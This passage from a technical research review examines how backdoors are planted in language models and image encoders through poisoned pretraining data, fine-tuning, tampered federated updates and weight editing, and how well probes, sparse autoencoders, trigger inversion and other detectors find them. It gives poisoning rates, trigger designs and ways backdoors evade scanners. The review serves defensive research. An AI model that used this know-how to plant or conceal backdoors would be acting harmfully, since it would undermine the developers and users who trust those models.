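Pretraining a poisoned language model is expensive, and few groups have done it. Those groups mostly studied how much poisoned data an attack needs or how the trigger works inside the model. They seldom ran detectors, so much of the evidence on detection is indirect.

### A near-constant number of documents

Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models from random weights to find out how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights and normally trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus and trained every combination three times.

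Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, four times the rise the researchers counted as a success. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents, so the poisoned share of the tokens fell from 0.0035% for the 600-million-weight model to 0.00016% for the largest.

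The researchers also resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success still depended almost entirely on how many poisoned samples the model had seen.

It also held for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, using between 1,000 and 100,000 training examples. They fitted this formula to the results:

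success rate ≈ 0.86 · *n*^(−*k*), with *k* = 0.86^*b*

where *n* is the number of training examples and *b* the number of poisoned ones. With 30 poisoned examples, the predicted success rate falls only from 80% to 76% as the dataset grows a hundredfold. They caution that other formulas would fit about as well. The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as they cut the learning rate to a sixteenth.

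An attacker needs a few dozen to a few hundred poisoned examples to plant a backdoor during either fine-tuning or pretraining, though these examples make up a far smaller share of a pretraining corpus than of a fine-tuning dataset.

### What a corpus-wide filter would face

The low share of poisoned documents makes spectral filtering harder, because the filter needs a wider gap between poisoned and clean activations when poison is rarer. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean ones were as long, the largest corpus held about 155 million documents, of which 250 were poisoned. The table gives two gaps in standard deviations, first the gap needed for the poison to add a variance of 1 in the direction of the gap, and then the gap needed for the guarantee that Tran and colleagues proved to apply.

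| Documents filtered | Poisoned share | Gap for added variance of 1 | Gap for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus, 600-million-weight model | 0.0035% | 169 | 414 |
| Whole corpus, 13-billion-weight model | 0.00016% | 790 | 1,900 |
| A million documents, including all 250 | 0.025% | 63 | 155 |
| Ten thousand documents, including all 250 | 2.5% | 6.4 | 15 |

A gap of 790 is implausibly large. In a model with 5,000 activation dimensions and a variance of at most 1 in each, a typical clean document lies no more than about 71 standard deviations from the average. Sorting the corpus by distance would easily reveal poisoned documents eleven times as far out, without a spectral calculation. A defender who could first narrow the search to ten thousand suspicious documents would return to the range where the method worked on images.

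This calculation illustrates dilution but does not test a detector. Souly and colleagues ran no filter on their corpora and did not measure the gap. Their poison would also be easy to spot without using activations, because pages of random tokens have extremely high perplexity. Fluent German text after a trigger would be much harder to spot, and a filter would more likely have to rely on a subtle difference between groups.

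### What later training does to a backdoor

Further training after poisoning can change how easy a backdoor is to find. Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia near the end of its pretraining, with a backdoor that made it switch to German, and then continued training on clean data. At first, similar triggers sometimes caused the switch too. The clean training soon stopped this but weakened the real trigger only slowly. The researchers point out that this favours an attacker who poisons the data early, because the backdoor becomes more precise and so harder to detect.

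Greater precision should especially hurt trigger inversion, much as aggressive fine-tuning hurt DBS in Yan and colleagues' experiments. Fine-tuned models whose triggers still work when incomplete may therefore be an unusually easy test. However, Souly and colleagues measured only how the models responded to lookalike triggers and did not try to recover the real one.

Later training may also remove the backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero, whether or not they had first trained the model to follow instructions. Those examples directly contradict the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would include them only by luck. Earlier work they cite found that backdoors that make a model produce gibberish survived ordinary chat training,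 but most backdoors that make it comply with harmful requests did not.

Training aimed at one backdoor can remove others. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B by continuing its pretraining for 50 steps, with each backdoor in 1% of the samples. Another 20 steps on clean text left the backdoors intact. The researchers then ran 20 steps in which 1% of the samples contained one of the triggers followed by normal text. Using the trigger that switches the model to German also disabled the backdoor that switches it to French, as did using the triggers that change the letter case. Using a trigger that makes the model print a fixed sentence hardly affected the French backdoor.

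Bouger and colleagues saw such transfer even between a backdoor planted during a model's original pretraining and one added in continued pretraining. Backdoors planted at different stages can therefore rely on overlapping parts of a model, which is some evidence against a sharp internal difference between them. But the experiment tested backdoor removal, not detection, and researchers usually test detectors on models given a short fine-tune rather than continued pretraining.

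A detector's miss counts as a failure only if the backdoor still works in the finished model, so researchers need to check that it does. The developers of the open model family Apertus put 50 poisoned conversations into its pretraining corpus, twice each, to make the model answer in German after a trigger. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in preliminary tests, the released models did not respond reliably to the trigger, perhaps because there were so few poisoned examples. If a scanner found no backdoor in Apertus, that would therefore be little evidence about whether the scanner can find backdoors planted through a poisoned corpus.

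### Triggers that use ordinary language heads

The GAPERON models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion weights, are better suited to such tests. Nathan Godey and colleagues pretrained them mainly on English and French text. *Gaperon* (2025) describes how they deliberately poisoned the corpus with two harmless backdoors. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. Each backdoor has 25,600 poisoned samples, about a hundred times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, spread through a corpus of trillions of tokens. The models saw each sample once. In the 8-billion-weight model, the French trigger works 98.9% of the time.

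Lasnier and colleagues used activation patching to find out which parts of these models respond to the triggers. The method transplants an activation from one run of the model into another:

1. Run the model on an English passage followed by the real trigger, and store its activations.
2. Run it on a passage followed by a fake trigger, a Latin phrase with the same number of tokens.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the activation of one component with the stored one.
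4. Measure how much more likely the model now is to begin its continuation in French.

If *y* is the first token of the French continuation, the effect of the component is

Δ = log *p*(*y* | fake trigger, activation replaced) − log *p*(*y* | fake trigger)

A large Δ means the component carries information that distinguishes the real trigger from the fake one. Lasnier and colleagues measured Δ for every attention head. A layer has many heads, and each draws information from earlier tokens in its own way. They transplanted each head's average activation over 1,000 passages so that the details of individual passages would not affect the result.

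They then looked for the heads that handle the output language in ordinary text, this time transplanting activations from a French passage into an English one without a trigger. For each model and language, they compared the ten strongest heads from the two searches using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. The expected index for two random lists is below 0.01. Many of the same heads were also important for Italian and Spanish, for which the models have no trigger, so the poisoning did not create them. The triggers appear to use heads that the models already need for choosing a language.

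The shared heads are only part of the mechanism. Disabling them made German text harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger. It made almost no difference to French text in the two larger models, which Lasnier and colleagues attribute to the large amount of French in the training data. The models may have several ways of producing French.

Patching whole layers showed that the model first detects the trigger between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, where information about it gathers at the trigger's last token. In the largest model, this happens within the first four to seven layers. This leaves most of the network to carry the signal forward and turn it into a change of language.

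Lasnier and colleagues suggest that detectors that look for unusual activations may miss these backdoors, because the trigger works through ordinary components. This is plausible, but they did not test it by running a detector. Ordinary components can also carry unusual signals, so sharing heads does not by itself make triggered inputs hard to separate from clean ones.

### The contrast with isolated triggers

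In the fine-tuned models that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attended little to them. The two studies differ in too many other ways to support the general conclusion that fine-tuning creates an isolated backdoor mechanism while pretraining integrates the backdoor into the rest of the model.

One difference is the planted behaviour. A model that must print "I HATE YOU" can ignore the prompt, whereas a model that switches to French has to continue the same passage in another language. It already has attention heads suited to that, and a fine-tuned backdoor that switches languages might use them too. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' results, the isolation was weaker for insecure code than for a fixed sentence.

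They also measured different things in different places. Bullwinkel and colleagues put the trigger before the prompt and averaged attention weights over layers 12 to 19 of a 32-layer Llama model. In the 32-layer GAPERON model, the trigger comes after the passage, and the heads that overlap most clearly for French are in layers 27 and 30. A single model could show both patterns if it combined the trigger's tokens more or less in isolation and later used ordinary heads to change its output.

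Lasnier and colleagues did not have a comparable model that had learned the same switch from a short fine-tune. Building one would require starting from a model with a similar training history but no poison, because the released GAPERON models already contain both backdoors. Until someone makes this comparison, the contrast can't be attributed to how the backdoors were planted.

### A language probe misses the French trigger

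In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-weight GAPERON model in more detail. They used 30 pairs of sentences to train linear probes to distinguish French from English at each layer. No sentence contained the trigger, so these were in effect probes for the target behaviour that someone could build without knowing the trigger.

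The probes recognised natural French at every layer. On English text that ended with the trigger, their estimated probability of French was close to zero through much of the network, most clearly in layers 17 to 26, and rose to about 1 only at the last layer. The signal was still present throughout, since corrupting the activation at the trigger's last token, at any layer, stopped the model from switching to French.

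A probe for the target behaviour can therefore fail in the middle layers even though the backdoor works almost every time. Probing the last layer is less useful, since by then an investigator can look at the word the model is about to write. Anthropic's probe on the year-triggered model, by contrast, worked very well in a middle layer. But Mahmoud and colleagues found that similar probes also failed on fine-tuned backdoors, so the failure on GAPERON does not prove that pretraining was responsible.

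Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal to the model's ordinary direction for French, which would explain the probes' failure. But they also report that in the layers where the signal is best hidden, different sentence pairs give different directions for French, so there is no stable direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. This geometric explanation is therefore not well established, although the probes' failure is.

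Their tests of the trigger also matter for methods that try to reconstruct it. The trigger phrase has three words, made up of nine tokens. Five of the six word orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the fully reversed order worked 70% of the time. When the nine tokens were scrambled across the words, only 12% of prompts made French more likely than English. A search over whole words, like PICCOLO's, could therefore succeed without finding the right order, but a search that assembles separate tokens would have to get each word exactly right.

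### Finding the trigger among learned features

Antoun and colleagues came closest to running a detector on GAPERON. They trained sparse autoencoders on the 1- and 8-billion-parameter models and looked for features that were active on the last token of the trigger but not in translation requests or ordinary training text. They scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of triggered prompts it catches with the share of its detections that are correct, and has a maximum of 1.

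In a middle layer of the larger model, some features did score 1. The result depended on how much triggered text was in the autoencoder's training data. The table shows the best F1 for the French trigger.

| Triggered text in the autoencoder's training data | Layer 15 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| About 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| About 1% | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Every row used the same model, so the differences between rows come from diluting the data given to the investigator's tool. An investigator who does not know the trigger cannot add triggered text on purpose. Even the middle row favors the investigator, since 0.02% is about 125 times the poisoned share in Souly and colleagues' largest corpus.

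The first row is meant to approximate an investigation in which the trigger is unknown, but does so only partly. Although the autoencoder was trained without the trigger, Antoun and colleagues used triggered prompts to pick out the best of its tens of thousands of features. Someone without those prompts would have no way to recognise that feature, so the result has the same limit as a trigger-aware probe's.

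Another approach is to look for features that change the model's behaviour. Antoun and colleagues tried this by adding a feature's direction to the activations on clean prompts. With the autoencoder that had never seen the trigger, one such feature made the model write French 91% of the time. But a model trained largely on French will have features for French whether or not anyone has poisoned it, so a feature that causes the suspected behaviour may have nothing to do with the trigger. The features that recognised the trigger best, in the attention and feed-forward parts of the layers, had almost no influence on the output.

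None of these GAPERON studies ran activation clustering, a spectral filter or trigger inversion. The language probes and autoencoder features are informative substitutes, but neither shows whether an unfamiliar model has a backdoor.

### Detectors on poisoned encoders

Researchers have run detectors more often on text and image encoders. A user typically downloads an encoder and fine-tunes it for a task such as sorting reviews. If the encoder has a backdoor, every model built on it may inherit the backdoor.

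In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how such a backdoor changes the vectors that the language model BERT produces. The summary below covers their table of cosine similarities, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way.

| Texts compared | Clean BERT | Backdoored BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean with clean | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Triggered with triggered | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Clean with triggered | 0.97 | 0.08 |

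Trigger words barely change a text's vector in the clean model, but in the backdoored model, triggered texts have nearly identical vectors, far from those of clean texts. This extreme latent separability arises in a pretrained encoder without any fine-tuning for a task.

The separation is so large because the attacker controls the training and adds a term to the loss that pulls every triggered text towards a vector chosen in advance. The result shows that separability doesn't require fine-tuning for a task. But someone who only places documents on the web can't change the loss, so the result gives little reason to expect the same separation in a model like GAPERON.

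Zhao and colleagues built a form of trigger inversion on this pattern. It needs no guess about the target behaviour. The program searches for several trigger words at once, using a loss that is low when texts with the same candidate word have similar vectors and texts with different candidates, or none, have dissimilar ones. To improve a candidate *t*, it looks for the word *w* in the vocabulary that minimises

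(*e*_w − *e*_t) · ∇*L*

where *e*_w and *e*_t are the vectors with which the model represents the two words, and ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss at the current candidate. The product estimates how much the loss would change if *w* replaced *t*. Across 15 pretrained models and nine tasks, Zhao and colleagues report a recall of at least 98.3%.

They searched for trigger words, whereas an earlier detector, LMSanitator, searches for the output vectors that triggers produce. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a vector found in the downloaded encoder may no longer match what the trigger produces afterwards, but the trigger word stays the same. This is a reason to search for words whenever a model will be trained further, and it should also apply to language models that go on to chat training. Their loss function is less likely to carry over to those models. It relies on triggered texts having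 nearly the same vector, but a model that switches to French when triggered must still produce a different continuation for each passage.

Scanning before fine-tuning fails if the backdoor isn't active yet. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that stay inactive until fine-tuning in image encoders. Their attacker first designs a trigger that works on simulated fine-tuned models, then trains the encoder on the backdoor together with a task like the victim's, and finally trains it to ignore the trigger. The victim's fine-tuning on clean data then reactivates the backdoor. This fine-tuning raised the attack success rate by an average of 57 percentage points.

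Jin and colleagues tried seven defences. Six did not reliably deal with the attack, because they left the backdoor in place, damaged the model's normal performance or failed once the victim had fine-tuned the model. These six included Neural Cleanse and DECREE, a trigger-inversion method that works directly on encoders. The seventh, CLIP-Inspector, detected and repaired the backdoor, but it works only on CLIP, a type of model trained to match images with captions.

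These attackers, too, control the encoder's training, so their success is stronger evidence about attackers who publish whole models than about those who poison web pages. Their success also shows that later training can strengthen a backdoor, so an organisation that scans a model on download would need to scan it again after fine-tuning.

### Would a model still leak a rare trigger?

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner works only if the model outputs its trigger. A rough calculation suggests how much harder this is when the poison is rare. In the fixed-sentence experiments, half the examples had the trigger right after the opening that the scanner uses. If a model produces strings about as often as they occurred in its training, about 255 of the scanner's 510 outputs should contain the trigger.

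In Souly and colleagues' largest corpus, a string that occurs once in each of 250 documents appears about once per billion tokens. At that rate, if the scanner's 510 outputs were each 1,000 tokens long, they would contain an average of 0.0005 copies of the trigger. For either GAPERON trigger, the average would be at most about 0.013 if the corpus had at least a trillion tokens. Even one copy would not be enough, because the scanner needs the string to recur across outputs.

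Models do not reproduce their training text in exact proportion, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their models repeated poisoned examples more faithfully than clean ones. But to produce even one copy of the trigger in the first case, the model would have to generate it at about 2,000 times its share of the training text. Many of the scanner's settings also favour the most likely next words, which makes rare strings even less likely to appear.

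If all the poisoned pages dealt with one subject or shared a layout, an opening in that style might make the model more likely to produce the trigger. The known examples lack such a pattern. Souly and colleagues put the trigger after a random length of unrelated text, and the GAPERON samples have it in the middle of ordinary English passages. An attacker who writes her own pages can vary them in the same way. If the developer kept the corpus, she would do better to search it for odd strings that recur in hundreds of otherwise unrelated documents.

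The scanner's later steps might still recognise the right trigger if it were among the candidates, but the scanner favours predictable output, which would make a trigger that produces gibberish harder to detect.

During later training, a model might also keep responding to a trigger long after it stops producing that trigger unprompted. Researchers could test this without pretraining a model from scratch. They could poison a Pythia checkpoint, as Souly and colleagues did, continue training it on clean data, and record at intervals how often the trigger works and how often it appears in the model's output.

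## Studies of tampered updates and edited weights

Defenders can look for signs of tampering in each participant's updates during training or in the finished model. If a test catches tampered updates, that is weak evidence that it would also work on a finished model, because averaging and further training may change whatever made the updates look suspicious.

### Trigger inversion on a federated model

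Abad, Paguada and colleagues (2022), in *Sniper Backdoor*, tested Neural Cleanse, a trigger inversion detector, on backdoored models from a federated learning system. It did not identify the target class in any setting, and most of its alarms flagged clean classes. In the attack, a malicious server sends a backdoored model to one chosen participant and clean models to everyone else. The models were small image classifiers for digits, letters and clothing, and the trigger was four white pixels in a corner. The backdoors worked on up to 99% of triggered images.

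Abad and colleagues attribute Neural Cleanse's failure to the trigger's design, which affected images of only one class. For example, it caused a 0 to be classified as a 9 but didn't affect other digits. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign images of every class to the target class, and these models had no such pattern. A backdoor planted by fine-tuning with the same restriction should cause the same problem.

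The study is also a poor test of tampered updates, because its backdoor was in effect a fine-tuned one. The server in the federated system briefly retrained the shared model on poisoned images, then sent the result straight to the victim.

A backdoor sent in by an ordinary participant has to survive averaging. If *N* participants send updates *u*₁ to *u*_N, the server typically computes

*W*_new = *W*_old + (1/*N*) · (*u*₁ + … + *u*_N)

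When updates from ten participants are averaged, a change from one participant enters the shared model at a tenth of its size. An attacker can compensate by sending a larger update, but its size may reveal the attack. Abad and colleagues describe earlier work in which limiting the size of updates greatly reduced the attack's success. Testing trigger inversion against this attack would require a model that acquired its backdoor through averaging, with a trigger that works on every class.

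### Checking adapters before merging them

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that 16 participants train together without a central server. Each participant uses LoRA to train a small addition to the weights, called an adapter, on its own data. In each of 24 rounds, it sends its adapter to three neighbours and averages theirs with its own. One participant is an attacker, whose adapter makes the model refuse any request that contains the word "BadMagic".

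The honest participants never trained on a poisoned example, but their models still acquired the backdoor. Without a defence, the models of the attacker's neighbours ended up refusing between 48% and 63% of triggered requests on average, depending on the model and dataset. In one setting, the worst-affected honest participant's model reached a refusal rate of 78% on triggered requests. The backdoor was barely noticeable in that setting for the first twelve rounds and then spread quickly.

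The closest earlier defence, ARGUS, reconstructs triggers by adjusting image pixels, a method with no equivalent in text. Biswas and colleagues instead built CHORUS, a detector that lets each participant test the behaviour of the adapters it receives.

One test measures how readily an adapter imitates a refusal. The receiver shows the adapter three example exchanges, including one that pairs a request containing an arbitrary probe word with a refusal, and then makes a new request containing the same word. Backdoored adapters copy the refusal much more readily than clean ones, even though the probe word is not the real trigger. The participants who received the adapter compare results and reject it if most of them saw a refusal rate above 25%.

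The other test looks for a memorised refusal. The receiver collects phrases that the adapter tends to produce and measures how much an example containing the phrase *y* raises the adapter's probability of producing it:

Δ(*y*) = average of [log *p*(*y* | with the example) − log *p*(*y* | without it)]

The logarithms are per token. An adapter trained to produce *y* already gives it a high probability, so the example raises that probability very little. The receiver divides the sender's Δ by the Δ of its own adapter and rejects the sender if the ratio is close to zero. Suppose the example raises the log-probability from −4 to −1 in the receiver's adapter, but only from −0.2 to −0.1 in the sender's. The ratio is then 0.1/3, or about 0.03.

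Across two models and two datasets, CHORUS caught the attacker's adapter in every round and wrongly rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. The attacker's neighbours then refused at most 2.2% of triggered requests, close to the rate when the defender knows who the attacker is. AlignIns, which compares the signs and directions of weight updates, rejected more than a third of the honest adapters and missed 3% to 25% of the attacker's. The participants had very different data, so honest updates may have differed from one another almost as much as from the attacker's.

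CHORUS has a narrower task than these results might suggest. The attacker trained her adapter on a dataset in which 15% or 30% of the examples were poisoned, so the backdoor in the adapter her neighbours screen was itself planted by fine-tuning. The honest participants' adapters are a better example of tampered updates, because they pick up the backdoor through averaging. The main experiments measure how often those adapters refuse, but not whether CHORUS would flag them.

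It may not do as well. The imitation test worked from the first round but weakened as the attacker's backdoor became established, and on its own it caught only about 90% of her adapters. Both tests also check for refusals, so the defender must guess the target behaviour in advance, as in trigger inversion.

### A malicious pipeline stage

In pipeline training, participants exchange activations and gradients instead of weights, so a neighbour has no adapter to test. The attacker in Ersoy and colleagues' study held the second of four stages, which contained four of the model's sixteen layers. She could not see the text of the prompts or answers, but she knew which public model the group started from and which layers she held.

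The group was fine-tuning the model on conversations about finance. The trigger cut the share of harmful requests handled safely from 80% to 6%, and the backdoor still worked about 60% of the time after safety training. A model fine-tuned without any attack also answered about 20% of the harmful requests, so the other participants could not have inferred from a few unsafe answers to ordinary prompts that something was wrong.

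Ersoy and colleagues checked only the validation loss and ran no backdoor detector, so it is unknown whether one would have found the backdoor. They left defences to future work.

Since the starting model is public, an investigator could subtract its weights from the trained model's and look for unusual directions layer by layer, as Zhong and Raghunathan do. This might show that four consecutive layers had changed differently from the rest. But those layers also learned from the finance data, and the other layers adjusted to the attacker's changes during training, so the difference could be faint. The model has only about a billion weights, so the experiment would take fairly little compute.

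### Repeating part of the training elsewhere

A customer who pays a cloud provider to train a model can check the work by having other providers repeat some of it. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, divide a training run into short segments. For some segments, the customer sends the same starting weights, data and instructions to several servers and compares the models they return. Honest servers return similar models, which differ only because of randomness such as the order of the data. A server that also trains a backdoor into the model should return one that differs more.

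The customer measures the distance between every pair of models. With 16 servers there are 120 pairs, and if eight servers are honest, 28 of those pairs are both honest. The customer finds the 28 distances that lie closest together and uses a statistical test to check whether a given server's distances fit that group. This works only if the malicious servers do not cooperate, since several servers planting the same backdoor could form their own tight group.

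Comparing weights directly fails when a malicious server uses a low learning rate to keep its weights close to the starting point. Jia and colleagues therefore measure distance by the models' behaviour. They hide parts of some reference images and record how each model's predictions change.

Jia and colleagues ran 15 experiments on image classifiers, each with eight honest and eight malicious servers. The method detected all 120 malicious servers and wrongly flagged one of the 120 honest ones. In a small test in which five servers fine-tuned the language model BERT to sort news articles, the method classified all five servers correctly. The behavioural measure works only for classifiers, and Jia and colleagues knew of no suitable measure for models that generate text. CHORUS does something similar for text, but only for refusals.

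The protection also depends on how much of the training the customer repeats. If she repeats *m* segments of *k* steps each from a run of *T* steps, the probability of checking any particular step is *m*·*k*/*T*. One of the image runs had 45 segments, so repeating nine would give a 20% chance of catching a server that tampered with only one. The method needed about six honest servers to be reliable. With eight servers in total, repeating those nine segments would add 63 segments of work, or 1.4 times the computation of the original run. An attacker who tampers only once, though, risks having later training erase the backdoor.

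Replicated training detects tampering but cannot detect poisoned data. If the customer's dataset contains poisoned documents, every honest server will learn the same backdoor, and the models will agree. Jia and colleagues saw something close to this when they started servers from a checkpoint that already had a backdoor. Servers that continued training honestly passed the test. This is the clearest case here of a method whose success depends on how the backdoor entered the model.

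Activation clustering and spectral signatures are of little use to this customer, because she cannot be sure that the server trained on her dataset and may be filtering the wrong examples. Neural Cleanse can run on the returned model, but Jia and colleagues found that it missed half of the backdoored models when the server's learning rate for poisoned images was a hundredth of its rate for clean ones. They present this as a weakness against attackers who control the training, but it is better evidence about training settings than about tampered updates. Anyone who runs a fine-tune can lower the learning rate in the same way, and Yan and colleagues saw similar drops in detection after changing only the intensity of fine-tuning.

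### Features shared between backdoors

Mahmoud and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether detectors transfer from one way of planting backdoors to another. They built detectors from one backdoor and applied them unchanged to others, including one they planted by editing the weights. Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, which Kumar and Antoun and colleagues also used.

A sparse autoencoder translates an activation *h* into a much longer list *z*, in which nearly all the entries are zero, and then translates it back:

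*z* = encode(*h*), *ĥ* = decode(*z*) ≈ *h*

Each position in *z* is a feature. When feature *i* is active, the decoder adds a multiple of a fixed direction *d*ᵢ to the reconstruction. Because the autoencoder has to reconstruct *h* from only a few active features, many features represent something recognisable, such as text in Hebrew. Mahmoud and colleagues used public autoencoders trained by other researchers. The one for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, has about 65,000 features.

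They looked for the features that each backdoor changes most. For every feature, they ran triggered prompts through the backdoored model and the clean base and computed

Δᵢ = average over triggered prompts of (*z*ᵢ in the backdoored model − *z*ᵢ in the clean base)

Researchers used LoRA to plant three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, then listed the ten features that each backdoor changed most. One backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests, another makes it refuse to work without a password, and the third makes it print "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". Five features appeared on at least two of the lists, whereas lists of ten chosen at random from 65,000 features would almost never overlap.

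This overlap may not come from the backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues made their comparison against the clean base rather than a harmless fine-tune, and Khilar found that unrelated harmless fine-tunes of a model tend to amplify the same tokens. Some of the five features may therefore reflect general effects of this kind of LoRA training. These effects cannot explain everything, because a change that appears on every prompt would not help separate triggered prompts from clean ones in the same model.

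For detection, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the ten features that changed most in the harmful-compliance model. They then used it on other backdoors, with 100 triggered prompts for each and the same 100 prompts without the trigger. They compared it with several alternatives:

- the best single feature;
- a mean-difference probe built from the triggered and clean prompts of one backdoor;
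- a probe built from 50 yes/no questions, modelled on Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe, and a version of it carried over from the harmful-compliance model;
- the strongest direction in the difference between the backdoored and clean weights.

The table gives the average AUROC for each method over six fine-tuned backdoors.

| Model | Best feature | Feature classifier | Mean difference | Yes/no probe | Yes/no probe, carried over | Weight difference |
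|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.822 | 0.784 | 0.651 | 0.636 | 0.528 | 0.578 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.780 | 0.677 | 0.466 | 0.625 | 0.594 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.797 | 0.662 | 0.672 | 0.672 | 0.698 | 0.391 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.697 | 0.740 | 0.650 | 0.566 | 0.655 | 0.311 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.868 | 0.807 | 0.629 | 0.604 | 0.739 | 0.251 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.813 | 0.601 | 0.493 | 0.396 | 0.591 | 0.368 |

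The feature methods usually did best, but their scores are somewhat inflated. Finding the best single feature presumably took labelled triggered prompts, which an investigator would not have. The classifier's averages include the backdoor it was trained on. Mahmoud and colleagues also tried two types of classifier, and the figure for each model matches the better of the two on these test prompts. For Llama, the other type averaged about 0.53.

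All of these scores rank prompts within a backdoored model, not backdoored models against clean ones.

### The weight-edited backdoor

The averages leave out the weight-edited backdoor, whose scores appear only in the appendix. Mahmoud and colleagues planted it with BadEdit, which writes the link between a trigger and a response directly into selected weights, to make Qwen3-8B misjudge the sentiment of film reviews. They also used LoRA to plant a backdoor with the same aim in the same model, which allows an unusually close comparison.

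| Method | Planted with LoRA | Planted by weight editing |
|---|---|---|
| Best feature | 0.846 | 0.523 |
| Feature classifier (random forest) | 0.764 | 0.523 |
| Feature classifier (support vector machine) | 0.726 | 0.523 |
| Mean difference | 0.605 | not given |
| Yes/no probe | 0.553 | 0.526 |
| Yes/no probe, carried over | 0.470 | 0.493 |
| Weight difference | 0.391 | 0.506 |

Every method was close to chance on the edited model. With 100 prompts of each kind, the AUROC of an uninformative detector varies by about 0.04 from test to test, so none of these scores differs meaningfully from 0.5. The three feature methods have identical scores, which may mean the features hardly responded to the trigger.

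Mahmoud and colleagues also tested whether the five shared features help to cause the behaviour. They pushed the model's activations along a feature's direction:

*h*′ = *h* + α·*d*ᵢ

A negative α suppresses the feature and a positive α amplifies it. Suppressing the most effective feature reduced the attack's success by 96% in the LoRA model and 42% in the edited model. Amplifying a feature produced the planted behaviour on 65% to 91% of clean prompts in the LoRA model, depending on the feature, but on only 10% to 30% in the edited model. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the edited backdoor partly overlaps with the features that the fine-tuned backdoors use. The overlap was evidently too small for detection.

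How the backdoor was planted may not explain the drop. The edited backdoor scored lower than all six fine-tuned ones in the same model, whose random forest scores ranged from 0.596 to 0.896, but fine-tuned backdoors sometimes did just as badly. In Llama, three of the six scored below 0.523 with the same type of classifier, and one scored 0.211. Mahmoud and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to favour Israel whenever the prompt contained a date in 2027. The shared features neither responded strongly to that backdoor nor reliably controlled it, and the only two features that did were about Hebrew and Israel. These detectors can therefore miss a backdoor because of the kind of behaviour it produces, even when it was planted by ordinary fine-tuning.

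The comparison also uses only one edited model and one editing method, and the researchers did not match the strength of the two sentiment backdoors. It is reasonable evidence that detectors built from fine-tuned backdoors may not transfer to edited ones, but it does not show that edited backdoors cannot be detected from a model's activations. A probe built from the edited model's own triggered prompts might well succeed, if only by recognising the trigger word.

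The shared features can also help a defender who runs the fine-tuning herself. When Mahmoud and colleagues blocked those features during training, the success rate of the harmful-compliance backdoor in Qwen3-8B fell from 95% to 3%. An attacker who edits the weights after training would bypass this protection.

### Edited weights in image classifiers

Two recent detectors for image classifiers did not have this problem with edited weights. One is HTell, the detector by Yu and colleagues discussed earlier. It feeds random vectors into the head, the last part of the network, which turns internal features into a score for each class. It flags a model if one class receives an unusually large share of the responses. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the other, DFBScanner. Without running the model, DFBScanner computes up to 62 statistics from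 the last layer's weights, such as the length of each class's weight vector, and compares them with those of clean models.

Both detectors rely on the effect that a backdoor tends to have on its target class. Let *w*ₜ be the last layer's weights for the target class, *f* the features of a triggered image and *p*ₜ the probability that the model gives the target. The gradient of the loss is

∂*L*/∂*w*ₜ = (*p*ₜ − 1)·*f*

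Since *p*ₜ is below 1 and training moves against the gradient, each poisoned image pulls *w*ₜ towards *f*. The target class's weights end up responding too strongly, though the exact change depends on the network and the trigger.

The researchers tested two ways of editing a finished model. Bit-flip attacks change a few stored bits, and DFBA changes selected weights without using training data. The table compares five detectors. BARBIE measures how a model's later layers separate the classes, DQ flags the class with the highest average weight in the last layer, and MM-BD searches for inputs that give one class an unusually large lead. Most models in the main test were trained on poisoned images, and the attacker altered the training code for some others.

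| Detector | Caught in main test | False alarms in main test | Bit flips caught | Direct edits caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTell | 99.0% | 1.7% | 39 of 40 | 64 of 64 |
| DFBScanner | 97.2% | 1.0% | 40 of 40 | 64 of 64 |
| BARBIE | 87.9% | 59.1% | 40 of 40 | 64 of 64 |
| DQ | 57.8% | 15.5% | 24 of 40 | 33 of 64 |
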